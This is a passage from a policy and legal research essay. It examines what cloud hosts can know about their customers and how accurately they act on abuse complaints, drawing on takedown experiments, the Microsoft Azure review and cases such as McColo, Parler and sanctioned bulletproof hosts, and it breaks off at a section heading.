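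The host's records contain everything needed to calculate how many operations a training run performs except utilisation, which can determine whether a customer crosses a reporting threshold. At 40% utilisation, the company in the training-run case performs about 1.03 × 10^26 operations, just above the threshold in the old executive order. At 30%, the total falls to 7.7 × 10^25, and no report is required.

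Measuring the chips' activity directly creates a different problem, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the example of a run declared as 10^25 operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes a model's unique operations from those the hardware performs. A reporting rule would have to specify which to count, because otherwise the host and the customer could correctly report different figures.

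The total is also only an upper limit for any one model, since the customer may have trained ten small ones. Heim and Egan propose using it as a first filter, with warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. To catch customers that split a training run among several hosts, they suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would let hosts identify shared heavy users without revealing their customer lists to each other.

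These errors are tolerable if the threshold is high, because very few customers will be near it. They would be a bigger problem under the much lower threshold of the November 2026 export rule, but that rule counts available computing power, so hosts do not need to estimate utilisation.

### Encryption and confidential computing

A customer can encrypt its stored files and keep the key, so the host cannot read them. But the data normally has to be decrypted before a chip can work on it, and a host that controls the machine's underlying software could in principle copy it from memory at that point.

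Confidential computing is meant to prevent cloud hosts from seeing a customer's code and data. The processor keeps them in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which the host's own software cannot read. Before sending the decryption key, the customer can get a signed statement from the chip identifying the software in that area and check that nobody has altered it. Heim and colleagues report that Nvidia's H100 and many modern AMD and Intel processors have this feature.

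*Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025, *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*) compares what the three largest providers promise. All three offer encryption and confidential computing. Microsoft promises not to build backdoors into its products or give governments its encryption keys. Amazon's confidential computing system limits its operators to a small set of maintenance commands, none of which can access customer data. Google's terms are looser because they let it process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services.

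Because hosts still have billing records, confidential computing should do little to weaken a rule based on total compute, but it would defeat a rule that required hosts to inspect training data. It might also help a regulator, since a customer could use the signed statement to prove one fact, such as that it had run a required safety test, while keeping the model secret. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

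### What the American government could demand

Lu argues that the government can probably require hosts to report usage figures. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) the Supreme Court held that it does not protect the telephone numbers people dial, since callers voluntarily give them to the phone company. Chip-hours and payment details are similar. The First Amendment limits laws that force people to speak, but under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) courts are lenient about commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. The amount of compute a customer used should qualify. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required hosts to consider whether a customer's model could help with malicious cyber activity, which is closer to an opinion.

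The contents of a customer's files are much better protected. Lu cites *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that phone-location records don't lose protection merely because a phone company holds them. She also compares encrypting data to locking a briefcase, since both show that the owner expects privacy.

A host that searches files for its own reasons does not violate the Fourth Amendment, which restrains only the government. But if a statute orders the search, the host may become the government's agent. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court held that Google did not act as a government agent when it scanned for known images of child sexual abuse, because the law required it to report such images but not to look for them. By that reasoning, a federal law requiring hosts to report what they already know would be less likely to violate the Fourth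 Amendment than one requiring them to search.

If the host cannot decrypt the data, the government might order it to build a tool that can. Lu considers this compelled speech, because courts have treated encryption code as expression and a cloud company's encryption reflects its public position on privacy. She expects a general mandate to fail, since it would expose much data unrelated to dangerous models. Apple made a similar compelled speech argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted software to unlock a gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the courts never settled the question.

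This is the weakest part of her case. The main decisions she relies on, one of which the court later withdrew, concerned academics who wanted to share encryption code with others. A decryption tool inside a data centre performs a task without communicating to an audience, and several scholars she cites think that purely functional code falls outside the First Amendment. A company's promises to customers can't decide the matter either. If they could, a manufacturer could turn any safety rule into a free-speech case by advertising that its product lacked the required part.

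Her Fourth Amendment argument is stronger, though also open to dispute. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting a message is like translating it, and that translation has never given a message constitutional protection. Courts disagree about whether customers give up their privacy by accepting terms of service that allow searches. Foreign customers, whom Washington most wants to check, may have no claim at all. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. A court might extend that ruling to a foreign company with no presence in the United States, although its data could be on a server in Virginia.

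Very detailed usage figures may be less safe to demand than Lu suggests. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the design of neural networks, and even users' text, from physical traces and other indirect signals. A customer could reasonably argue that a second-by-second record of its chips' activity is more like the location history in *Carpenter* than a list of dialled numbers. Hosts also have privacy rights. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that made hotels show the police their guest registers on demand, because the hotels had no chance to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker first.

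Lu accepts that there is a trade-off, because the information that is easiest to measure and least private may reveal little about the danger.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

A dispute over Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, shows unusually clearly what a host can learn without opening its customer's files. Microsoft's *statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (May 2025) responded to concerns that the Israeli military was using the company's technology to harm civilians in Gaza. The company said it had interviewed dozens of employees, reviewed documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence of such harm or of any breach of its terms. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry did on other companies' clouds.

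Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025) describes a joint investigation that The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published on 6 August 2025. They alleged that an Israeli military surveillance agency was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit that use. On 15 August, the company said that the report raised "additional and precise allegations" and announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling.

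By 25 September, Microsoft had cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that the company had never opened the ministry's files. It had examined its own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and found evidence for parts of the reporting, including that the ministry used AI services and storage in the Netherlands. Smith said The Guardian's sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

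Microsoft could therefore establish from its own records how much data the ministry stored, where, and which AI services it used, but it relied on the journalists for the allegation that the files were recordings of civilians' calls. Storing a large volume of data in the Netherlands is not suspicious in itself, and the first review had not recognised a violation. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation*, the completed investigation matched the interim findings and still did not examine the files' contents.

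The Microsoft case supports a duty to act on notice more strongly than it supports a duty to monitor. Once the allegation was specific, Microsoft could check it against billing and business records in about six weeks. But the allegation came from journalists with inside sources, which few people harmed by a cloud customer have. Microsoft also acted under its own contract, so it did not have to prove the allegation in court.

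Some Microsoft employees may also have known things that the company's leadership did not. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties* reports that the investigation examined whether staff at the Israeli subsidiary had fully informed the leadership about the military's use of Azure. The subsidiary's general manager left after the investigation, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Employees who help a large customer set up its systems may learn things that usage records don't show, so a court asking what a host knew should look beyond its abuse team. Microsoft has since promised tighter human-rights checks on security customers and new channels for employees to report concerns, according to Adelson (2026), in *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200*.

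### Tests that would settle the question

Researchers could settle much of the argument about classification by testing it in working data centres. Several hosts would run a classifier on ordinary customers' accounts for a few months while an outside team hid training runs among them. The most important result would be the number of innocent customers flagged in a month, since a rate for 30-second stretches is a poor measure of how often a host would wrongly report someone.

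A separate experiment is needed to test whether usage records can reveal a harmful purpose. Hosts could give investigators the usage records of accounts they have closed for abuse, mixed with those of ordinary customers and stripped of names, and ask them to pick out the abusive ones. If the investigators succeeded, it would be reasonable to expect hosts to monitor usage records for signs of abuse. If they did no better than chance, a monitoring duty would force hosts either to read customers' content or to guess.

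The hosts could then add the customer's public website and any complaints to the file and repeat the experiment. The improvement would show how much of a host's useful knowledge comes from outside its own machines, and so how much a law should rely on notices.

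## How accurately hosts act on notices

A cloud host that learns about abuse mainly from complaints has to tell good complaints from bad ones. Since 2003, researchers have tested how well intermediaries do this, mostly with web pages, search results and hacked websites. They have found that intermediaries sometimes remove lawful material, leave unlawful material up, or respond to a complaint so broadly that they also remove unrelated lawful material.

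| Mistake | On a website | On a rented server running an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Removing lawful material | The host deletes a book chapter whose copyright has expired | The host suspends a virtual fitting room after a false complaint that it undresses people |
| Leaving unlawful material | A pirated film stays up after a precise notice | The nudify app keeps running after a precise notice |
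| Removing too much | The site deletes 15 comments because of a complaint about one | The host stops the customer's image app, web shop and payroll together |

Suppose a host receives 1,000 complaints, of which 700 are justified. If it acts on all of them, it removes 300 lawful items along with the 700 unlawful ones. If it ignores them all, it removes nothing lawful but leaves 700 unlawful items up. The best-known tests use only false complaints, so they would give a perfect score to a host that ignored every complaint.

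### Mill and Multatuli

In 2003, Ahlert, Marsden and Yung posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which was long out of copyright, with one British and one American provider. They complained to both companies on behalf of a fictitious John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation. Ahlert (2004), in *How Liberty was lost on the internet*, reports that the British provider took the page down almost immediately, while the American one replied with detailed questions.

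The researchers thought the law explained the difference, because American copyright law required formal statements from a complainant and European law did not. But the American provider might also have removed the page if the researchers had continued. It asked the complainant to declare good faith, and they stopped there (Nas, 2004, *The Multatuli Project*). Nothing suggested that its staff had looked at the page. The test therefore shows that the formality deterred people who were unwilling to make a false declaration, but it reveals little about what would happen with people who are willing.

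Two pages are also far too few to compare legal systems. In a 2021 review of the evidence, Erickson and Kretschmer write that the providers removed the material "in nearly all cases", but by Ahlert's own account, one of the two did.

In 2004, Bits of Freedom, the Dutch digital-rights group Nas worked for, ran a larger version of the test. It posted a text by Multatuli, a nineteenth-century Dutch author, with ten Dutch providers. The text opened with a line dating it to 1871 and ended with a note that it was in the public domain. The group then complained to the providers from a Hotmail account, posing as the legal adviser to a fictitious E.D. Dekkers society.

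Seven of the ten providers removed the text. One did so within three hours, telling the complainant that it normally wanted written proof but had made an exception. Two others sent him a questionnaire. He repeated his claim and gave the telephone number of Rotterdam's city hall, and both then told the customer to remove the page within 48 hours. Another provider sent him the customer's address, year of birth and telephone number, which he had not asked for.

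The three providers that left the text up were not all careful. XS4ALL was the only one of the ten that showed it had read the page. UPC distrusted the Hotmail address and asked for proof that the society existed. Freeler never dealt with the complaint, and would presumably have done the same with a justified one.

Even if Nas had drawn the ten providers at random, seven removals would be compatible with a true removal rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The design also made removal more likely because the fictitious customer never answered, whereas Nas expected most real customers to reply or take the material down themselves. One of the seven providers told the complainant that it could not judge copyright disputes, so he would have to go to the police or a court if its customer claimed to have permission. An email from the customer making that claim might have kept the page online.

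### Flawed complaints in India

Indian government rules issued in April 2011 gave intermediaries 36 hours to act on complaints about many kinds of unlawful content. For *Intermediary Liability in India*, Dara (2011) sent deliberately flawed complaints to seven prominent search engines, news sites and other services, whose names he withheld. He judged that six of them removed too much.

His results are most useful for showing that hosts can remove far more than a complaint identifies. He complained to one news site about a single reader's comment on a regional political movement, and the site deleted all 15 comments under the article. A second news site deleted eight consecutive comments when he had complained about one. A search engine received a complaint that listed only the home pages of three gambling-related websites, each with more than 2,000 pages in the engine's index. Although it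 insisted that the rules did not apply to it, the search engine dropped all three sites completely. One site published only papers on the mathematics of gambling, and the other two had sections for games of skill, such as chess, without prize money.

The second news site deleted the readers' comments but refused to remove one of its own articles, which Dara had complained about in the same notice. It defended the article as comment on a public issue, though the deleted comments were about the same issue. Dara concluded that companies focus their limited legal effort on the material that matters most to them commercially. If he is right, a cloud host will carefully examine a complaint about a large customer but simply suspend a small customer.

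The count of six is less reliable. One company rejected the complaint in writing, but the links disappeared from its search results. Dara later learned that the company might have been buying those results from another search engine in his sample, in which case he counted one decision twice. A cloud reseller may likewise reject a complaint about its customer but lose the machines because its own supplier accepted the complaint.

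Dara also judged for himself what was lawful, which is harder with gambling sites than with a book from 1871. Two of the three sites did offer gambling, so removing some of their pages may have been correct. Only one company, a shopping site, refused outright. Dara had asked it to stop selling a brand of nappies because they could cause a rash and so "harm minors".

### What complainants actually send

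False complaints show how intermediaries react to bad notices, but not how common such notices are. To measure that, researchers have used Lumen, an archive formerly called Chilling Effects, to which Google and a few other companies send copies of the notices they receive. For *Efficient Process or "Chilling Effects"?* (2006), Urban and Quilter read all 876 notices that the archive had received between January 2002 and August 2005. According to the summary in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), nearly 10% of the notices lacked something the statute requires, and another 31% raised serious questions about the copyright claim itself. Some of those questions concerned possible fair use, the American exception that allows certain unlicensed uses, such as criticism.

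Employees or lawyers wrote most of those early notices one at a time, but by 2013 software was finding the material and sending most notices. Urban and colleagues hand-checked a random sample of 1,826 from 108 million removal requests made over six months of that year. In 4.2% of the sample, the link plainly led to something other than the work in the complaint. One request about the singer Usher's recordings linked to a film called *The House of Usher*, and one about the television series *Girls* linked to an episode of *New Girl*. If the sample is representative, about 4.5 million requests had this fault.

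A much larger share of requests, 28.4%, raised clear questions about their validity. Just over half of these had possible defects under the statute, such as failing to identify the work or the material properly, and about a quarter involved possible fair use. A person should have reviewed these requests before anyone acted on them, though many of the claims may have been sound.

The study has other limits. Nearly all the requests concerned Google's web search, and more than two-thirds targeted sites for finding or sharing files, where copying is often blatant. The researchers studied requests, so their percentages are not rates of wrongful removal. They probably also missed some errors. In 26% of cases the material had disappeared before they could check it, and they presumed those requests valid unless something suggested otherwise. Google also withheld some of the requests it had rejected.

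Some of the senders' software was badly out of date. MarkMonitor, which also sent the notices in *Cox*, made more than 57,000 requests to remove links to four file-sharing sites that had closed in 2012. This is a reason not to accept a notice just because a professional firm sent it, though it does not discredit MarkMonitor's notices to Cox, which came from a separate system that traced downloads.

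Erickson and Kretschmer think accuracy has improved since Google introduced structured forms and a programme for trusted senders. A 2014 study by Daniel Seng, cited by Urban and colleagues, provides some evidence against this. It found that Google accepted 96.2% of requests from trusted senders, slightly less than the 97.5% Google reported for all senders. For three trusted senders, the rate was below 86%. However, acceptance rates are a poor measure of accuracy if Google also accepts bad requests.

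#### One woman's 53%

Urban and colleagues drew a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search. Most senders were individuals or small businesses, and 70.2% of the requests raised serious questions. One woman in Sweden had sent 53% of the sample. She was in an online dispute that began with modelling photographs of her, and most of her requests targeted written posts she considered defamatory or threatening. Copyright law does not cover defamation or threats, so the researchers judged all her requests likely to be invalid. Excluding her requests, 36.8% of the sample raised serious questions.

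She may have had a genuine grievance and used the wrong procedure because no other was available. The woman in the image-app case could easily do the same. If her host has a well-run copyright form but no procedure for reporting intimate images, its staff may correctly reject her copyright notice and leave the app running.

#### Parodies

Erickson and Kretschmer followed 1,839 music video parodies uploaded in 2012. Over four years, 40.8% of them disappeared, and the researchers attributed 32.9% of the takedowns to copyright notices. Many parodies should have qualified for an exception to copyright, but no court ruled on the individual videos, so the study cannot establish how many removals were wrong.

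### Careful readers and automatic systems

Urban and colleagues also surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and notice senders. Most of the services still received few notices and had employees read them. A smaller group received hundreds of thousands or millions a year and used software to process nearly all of them. Some services in this group also did more than the statute required, by filtering uploads or letting favoured copyright owners remove material directly.

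Some services had a person read each notice and still complied with bad ones. Four reported that they removed everything they received complaints about. Another, which had a review board for difficult cases, compared rejecting a notice to "betting the company". One service asked complainants to withdraw their notices when a use looked fair, but removed the material if they insisted. The services most willing to refuse received manageable numbers of notices and had loyal user communities.

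Reviewers were most suspicious of people sending their first notice, who in their experience most often misunderstood or abused the procedure. This is a sensible way to use scarce time, but it disadvantages injured people who are new to the process. The woman in the image-app case, who will write to her host once, gets less trust than an enforcement firm that has sent thousands of notices.

Many notices also went to the wrong company. At one service with a heavy load of requests, 7% to 8% concerned material that was not on its servers, and staff might search six times before giving up. Cloud hosts whose customers use a content delivery network should expect more misdirected notices.

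### Why so few customers object

In theory, an American customer can correct a wrongful removal by sending a counter-notice, but only one of the companies that Urban and colleagues interviewed received more than a handful of counter-notices a year. Many received none, including large services that handled thousands of notices.

The interviews suggest several reasons why users might not contest a notice. Few users know copyright law, and the notices frighten them. A user who objects has to give the complainant a name and address, and risks being sued by a company with far better lawyers. One service described cases in which allegedly abusive former husbands complained about women's photographs to learn where the women lived. Even if the objection succeeds, the user normally waits at least ten business days for the material to be restored, by which time a political advertisement or a seasonal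 sale may be worthless. A search engine does not have to tell a website's owner about the notice.

The few people who do object are not always honest. A copyright owner that had sent Google nearly 9,000 notices received seven counter-notices in two years. Two corrected mistakes the owner had made, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites, which the owner believed were counting on never being sued in their own countries. The number of counter-notices is a bad measure of wrongful removals because innocent users may not object and some pirates do.

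Cloud customers may be more likely to object to notices. One service that closed accounts after a third notice found that users who had ignored the first two were much more willing to object when they were about to lose their accounts. A company whose product runs on the server has at least as much to lose. It probably also has a lawyer, and its name and address are often already public.

### Reports that got results

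An experiment on hacked websites provides better evidence that notices can work. Criminals often break into ordinary sites and use them to spread malware, software that infects visitors' computers. In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) randomly assigned such sites to receive a detailed report, a brief report or no report. After one day, 32% of the sites with a detailed report were clean, compared with 13% of those without one. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%. Sites that received a brief report were cleaned at about the same rate as those that received none.

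The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the samples of copyright notices. It also gives a realistic idea of how much a notice helps, since nearly half the sites recovered without one.

Between December 2014 and February 2015, another team sent 480 reports about infected websites to the sites' owners and hosting companies. Each report came from an individual, a university or an anti-malware organisation. Detailed reports again increased cleanup compared with a control group, but the sender's reputation made no measurable difference. This is encouraging for unknown complainants, although recipients could check for an infection themselves instead of trusting the sender.

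*Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers* (Vasek, Weeden and Moore, 2016) studied malware addresses that StopBadware, a non-profit, had shared with hosting companies. Sharing had an immediate effect on the reported addresses. But the companies had asked for the data, so they were probably more willing to act than the average host.

In malware cases, the host and its customer usually both want the malware removed. *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* describes cleanup as largely voluntary, so each party's incentives matter. The owner of a hacked shop is also a victim and loses business while the malware is there. The malware experiments therefore support forwarding a complaint to a customer like OpenAI in the Medicare case, but they are weak evidence for forwarding one to the operator of a nudify app.

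These studies also have the opposite weakness to the tests with Mill and Multatuli. The researchers reported only real infections, so the results don't show how many healthy sites the same companies would have shut down after a false report.

Some companies restrict a customer without ending the service. One internet access provider quarantined home customers with infected machines, limiting what they could do online until they dealt with the infection. It quarantined 1,208 customers, some more than once, for a total of 1,736 quarantines.

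### Making a wrongful removal cost something

The companies that Urban and colleagues interviewed said they were cautious because leaving up infringing material could cost them more than removing lawful material. An American court can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work, while a customer whose material is wrongly removed has little chance of recovering anything from the host. Someone who sends a false notice owes only the losses that the other side can prove.

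Suppose a host would owe $150,000 for leaving an unlawful service running and would lose $1,000 in profit by suspending the customer. It would save money on average by suspending whenever it thought a complaint had more than about a 0.7% chance of being justified. If the host also had to pay $50,000 for a wrongful suspension, that threshold would rise to about 26%. For a customer worth $60,000 in profit, the threshold would be 40% even without that payment. If the host faced no liability for leaving the service up, it would have no financial reason to suspend anyone.

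Fiala and Husovec tested part of this reasoning in a 2018 experiment, which Erickson and Kretschmer summarise. In the baseline version, participants playing providers removed too much, and those playing creators rarely objected. When creators could use alternative dispute resolution, which settles disputes outside the courts, providers made fewer mistakes and creators earned more.

The experiment's participants played for small sums, so the effect may differ in size for a cloud company's lawyers. The direction of the effect is plausible, since a provider takes more care when it expects someone to challenge its mistakes, especially if it must pay for them. The Digital Services Act does not offer ordinary cloud customers this kind of out-of-court settlement.

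Other proposals would leave the host less to judge. Nas wanted providers to keep the material online while giving customers at least three working days to answer a notice. If the customer did not reply, the provider could block the material only in cases of immediate danger, unmistakable illegality or proven financial damage. If the customer gave reasons, the dispute would go to court. Dara suggested a simpler test, whether the customer is willing to defend the material in court.

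Dara's test suits the image app, because an operator that hides behind companies in several countries is unlikely to appear before a judge. A legitimate maker of clothes-changing software would probably promise to defend itself in court and stay online. The test would still fail against operators who make that promise and then cannot be found, like the file-sharing sites that sent false counter-notices. A host could reduce that risk by accepting the promise only from customers whose identity it has verified.

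### Well-written complaints and a public database

One company told Urban and colleagues that it looked more closely at notices with misspelled words or careless reasoning. Language models have made this check less useful, because anyone can now use one to produce a fluent complaint with the right statutory phrases in a few seconds, whether or not it is true. The malware experiments make this more worrying, since detail persuaded people to act and a model can easily invent it. Hosts will have to rely more on things they can check themselves, such as whether the address in the notice exists and whether the service does what the complainant describes.

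The same tools help honest complainants. Someone who has never heard of article 16 of the Digital Services Act can now use them to write a complete notice, so a host is less likely to dismiss the complaint for a missing formality.

The Digital Services Act also created a far larger data source than Lumen. Online platforms, except small ones, must send the European Commission a statement of reasons for each restriction they impose, and the Commission publishes these in a database. Each entry gives the type of restriction, the legal or contractual ground and whether software was involved. Entries do not include the deleted material, so researchers cannot check whether a decision was right, and the database omits decisions not to act.

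The database also omits most companies that supply computing power, because a firm that only rents out servers is not an online platform and need not send the Commission its statements of reasons. Extending that duty to suspensions by cloud hosts would at least show how often hosts suspend services and on what grounds.

### Suspending an AI service

The excessive removal that Dara observed is likely to be worse at a cloud host. The news sites he studied could have deleted one comment but chose to delete more. A host of rented servers often has no narrower option than stopping the machine, so it can remove too much even when it reads the complaint carefully.

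The tendency to remove lawful material will carry over to cloud hosts only where the law exposes them to liability for ignoring a notice. A European host that receives a precise notice risks losing its exemption, so its incentives resemble those of the companies in the Dutch test. An American host that merely rents out servers faces much less legal risk after *Cox* and under Section 230, so it is more likely to leave a harmful service running. In both places, revenue gives hosts a further reason to leave a service running. Three of the Dutch providers offered free dial-up accounts, and losing such a customer cost them very little, whereas an AI company may pay its host thousands of dollars a month.

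The 4.2%, 28.4% and 70.2% figures describe complaints about links in Google's search results in 2013, and they do not apply to complaints about AI services. Those complaints come from different people and concern different harms, and the host has to judge a running program whose output varies.

One of Dara's smaller tests shows why that is difficult. He sent a news site a screenshot of a gambling advertisement beside one of its articles. The site checked the page, saw a different advertisement and sent back its own screenshot as proof that nothing was wrong. Both screenshots could be genuine, because the page showed different advertisements each time it loaded. An image model's output also varies, so a host that tries the app once and gets a harmless picture has learned little. The operator may also have blocked the host's test while serving everyone else.

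In the most useful experiment, researchers would send cloud hosts both true and false complaints about AI services. They would rent servers from many hosts and run two kinds of service on them. One would be lawful, such as a virtual fitting room that refuses to undress anyone. The other would plainly break the host's terms without hurting anybody, for instance by writing fraudulent emails and sending them only to the researchers' own addresses. Each account would also run an unrelated website, to test whether the host took that down too.

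The researchers would then randomly vary how detailed each complaint was and whether the customer answered it. The answers matter because the Dutch test measured only what happens when the customer is silent. For each complaint, they would record whether the host forwarded it, asked questions, restricted the service or suspended the account, and how long that took.

Researchers would need about 93 accounts in each group, nearly ten times as many as Nas had in total, to detect a fall in wrongful suspensions from 70% to 50% when the customer replies. They would also need permission. Dara acknowledged that some institutions might consider his method unethical, and a false copyright notice can make its sender liable in the United States. A regulator could solve both problems by arranging the test with the hosts in advance, as long as the employees handling complaints did not know which were false.

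## Whether cutting off a customer stops the harm

Even a justified suspension may achieve little, because the customer may rent machines from another supplier the next day. How much it achieves depends mainly on how many other suppliers would accept the customer and how long a move takes. There is little evidence about AI services, but researchers and officials have documented what happened after suspensions in several older cases.

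### McColo and the return of spam

In 2008 McColo, a server-hosting company in California, rented machines to fake pharmacies, distributors of child sexual abuse images and the controllers of several botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that send spam on command. Complaints to McColo had no effect. On 11 November, the two companies that connected it to the internet cut it off after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation. Clayton (2009) explains in *How much did shutting down McColo help?* that the controllers of six major botnets could no longer reach their hijacked computers, which stopped sending spam.

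Clayton measured the effect at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam fell sharply and stayed down for the remaining two weeks of his data, while legitimate email hardly changed. Messages to nonexistent addresses dropped from as many as 900,000 a day to about 50,000.

Other estimates of the fall in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists of spam sources, saw about 60% fewer delivery attempts. It thought the lowest figures came from companies that counted only the spam that got past such lists. The disconnection very likely caused the fall, because the botnets started sending spam again when McColo later regained a connection for a few hours through another carrier.

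Two weeks after the shutdown, estimates of spam ranged from under half to about two-thirds of the old level, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008). Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) reports that full recovery took four months. Google's researchers suspected that spammers were changing their methods so that no single shutdown could hurt them as much again (Hines, 2009).

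If spam fell by 60% and climbed back evenly over 18 weeks, the shutdown prevented about five and a half weeks' worth of spam at the old rate. If spam had already reached two-thirds of its old level after two weeks, the shutdown prevented about three and a half weeks' worth. That is a large effect for decisions by two companies, but it was temporary.

### Parler

Parler was a lightly moderated social network, popular with American conservatives, that ran on Amazon's cloud. Amazon said it had complained to Parler for weeks about posts encouraging violence. On 9 January 2021, three days after the riot at the U.S. Capitol, Amazon told Parler that service would stop at the end of the next day. Parler admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary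 Injunction* (2021).

Ten days after the cutoff, Parler had only a bare-bones page, which it ran through a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle*). It relaunched with another host on 25 February (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023).

*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* used data from panels of Americans who had agreed to let a research company track their internet use. It compared 344 people who had used Parler in December 2020 with 652 who had used similar sites, such as Gab and Rumble, but had spent little or no time on Parler. While Parler was shut down, its users' chance of visiting one of the other sites on a given day rose by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 on phones, relative to the comparison group. Their chance of visiting any of these sites, including Parler, did not fall significantly.

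A sample of this size could miss a modest fall, and those weeks were unusually tense. The researchers counted visits, so they cannot tell whether the shutdown prevented any violence, which was Amazon's stated reason for acting. But Parler's users had somewhere else to go, even while Parler struggled to find a host.

Parler also tightened its moderation. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) reports that existing users then posted less toxic material, though they shared more links to questionable sources. Losing suppliers may have encouraged Parler to adopt the new rules, but the comparison cannot separate that pressure from its other reasons. Some users had also left for other sites.

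### The sex-trafficking exception

The 2018 law that narrowed Section 230 for sex trafficking also made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Congress passed it to put such sites out of business. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, reports that many operators moved their sites abroad, mainly to Europe, to escape American prosecution. Justice Department officials said that many had moved their servers, hosting and domain registrations to countries where prostitution is legal. Buyers and sellers scattered across many smaller sites.

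GAO could not attribute these changes to the law alone. Federal authorities had seized Backpage, the largest site in the market, five days before the law took effect. The seizure would have scattered Backpage's users even without the law.

By March 2021, prosecutors had used the new crime once, and no victim had won damages under the accompanying provision. Officials said the law was new and older statutes, such as those on racketeering and money laundering, had worked well. The law still had some effect, since some operators left to avoid it. Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021) reports that critics complained the law had harmed sex workers and chilled lawful speech.

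When a cloud host cuts off a customer, the harm can continue and become harder to investigate. According to a 2019 FBI document, the bureau's ability to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators fell significantly after Backpage closed. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, but foreign sites often do not, and a formal request through another government can take months or years.

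### Sanctions on hosts for criminals

Some hosts, known as "bulletproof" hosts, attract criminals by ignoring complaints. Governments have begun to impose sanctions that forbid others to do business with these hosts.

In May 2025, the European Union sanctioned Stark Industries, a host registered in Britain, and the two brothers behind it for enabling Russian cyberattacks and disinformation. The press had learned of the plan 12 days earlier. According to *One Step Ahead*, by the security company Recorded Future, Stark had begun moving parts of its network in April. Nine days after the sanctions, its parent company announced that a new brand had taken over the business. The brand's website named a Dutch company that presented itself as a recruitment firm. Recorded Future judged the sanctions "largely ineffective".

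The sanctions also did not cover MIRhosting, a Dutch company that connected Stark to the internet, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Stark's customers could keep working because this connection remained, whereas McColo had gone offline because both of its connections failed at once.

On 18 May 2026, Dutch investigators arrested two men they believe had helped the sanctioned business continue, and seized more than 800 servers. They suspect that the supposed recruitment firm was a front (Willkie, 2026). MIRhosting's founder, Andrey Nesterenko, denies evading sanctions and says the equipment and customers had changed hands before the sanctions. The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe* reports that the investigation is continuing.

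The United States had a similar experience with a host called Aeza. Within weeks of American sanctions in 2025, the security company Silent Push saw blocks of Aeza's internet addresses begin moving to a company named Hypercore. Four months later, the Treasury Department sanctioned Hypercore as a front for Aeza, in the same announcement as a Russian host, Media Land (Associated Press, 2025, *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations*). Britain's National Crime Agency predicted in *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025) that such measures would make it harder for criminals to plan attacks and profit from them, but it published this on the day of the announcement, before anyone could measure the effect.

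### Why a bank may be harder to replace than a host

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) examined which of a spammer's suppliers would be hardest to replace. The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, traced the companies that hosted and registered the sites, and placed more than 100 orders for goods such as drugs, counterfeit watches and software to learn which banks took the money. They reasoned that losing a supplier costs a spammer the price of a replacement plus the sales lost in the meantime.

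By that measure, hosts were poor targets. One Romanian company ran more than 10% of the web servers behind the advertised sites, but a spammer could choose among thousands of other hosts. One that tolerated spammers might charge as little as $30 a month. By contrast, three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods. Few banks would knowingly accept such business, and opening a new account took days or weeks.

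Nobody had cut off those banks, so the 95% is an estimate of how much trade a cutoff could have interrupted. The researchers kept placing orders for another four months and found only one new bank, which suggests that banks were scarce. But several large pharmacy businesses had moved to it, so replacing a bank was possible.

Payments may also be a weaker point of control than they were in 2010. GAO found that sex-advertising sites accept virtual currency and gift cards as well as credit cards. The general lesson is still useful. Even a supplier with a large market share has power over a customer only to the extent that the customer would struggle to replace it.

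### Moving an image app and moving a training run

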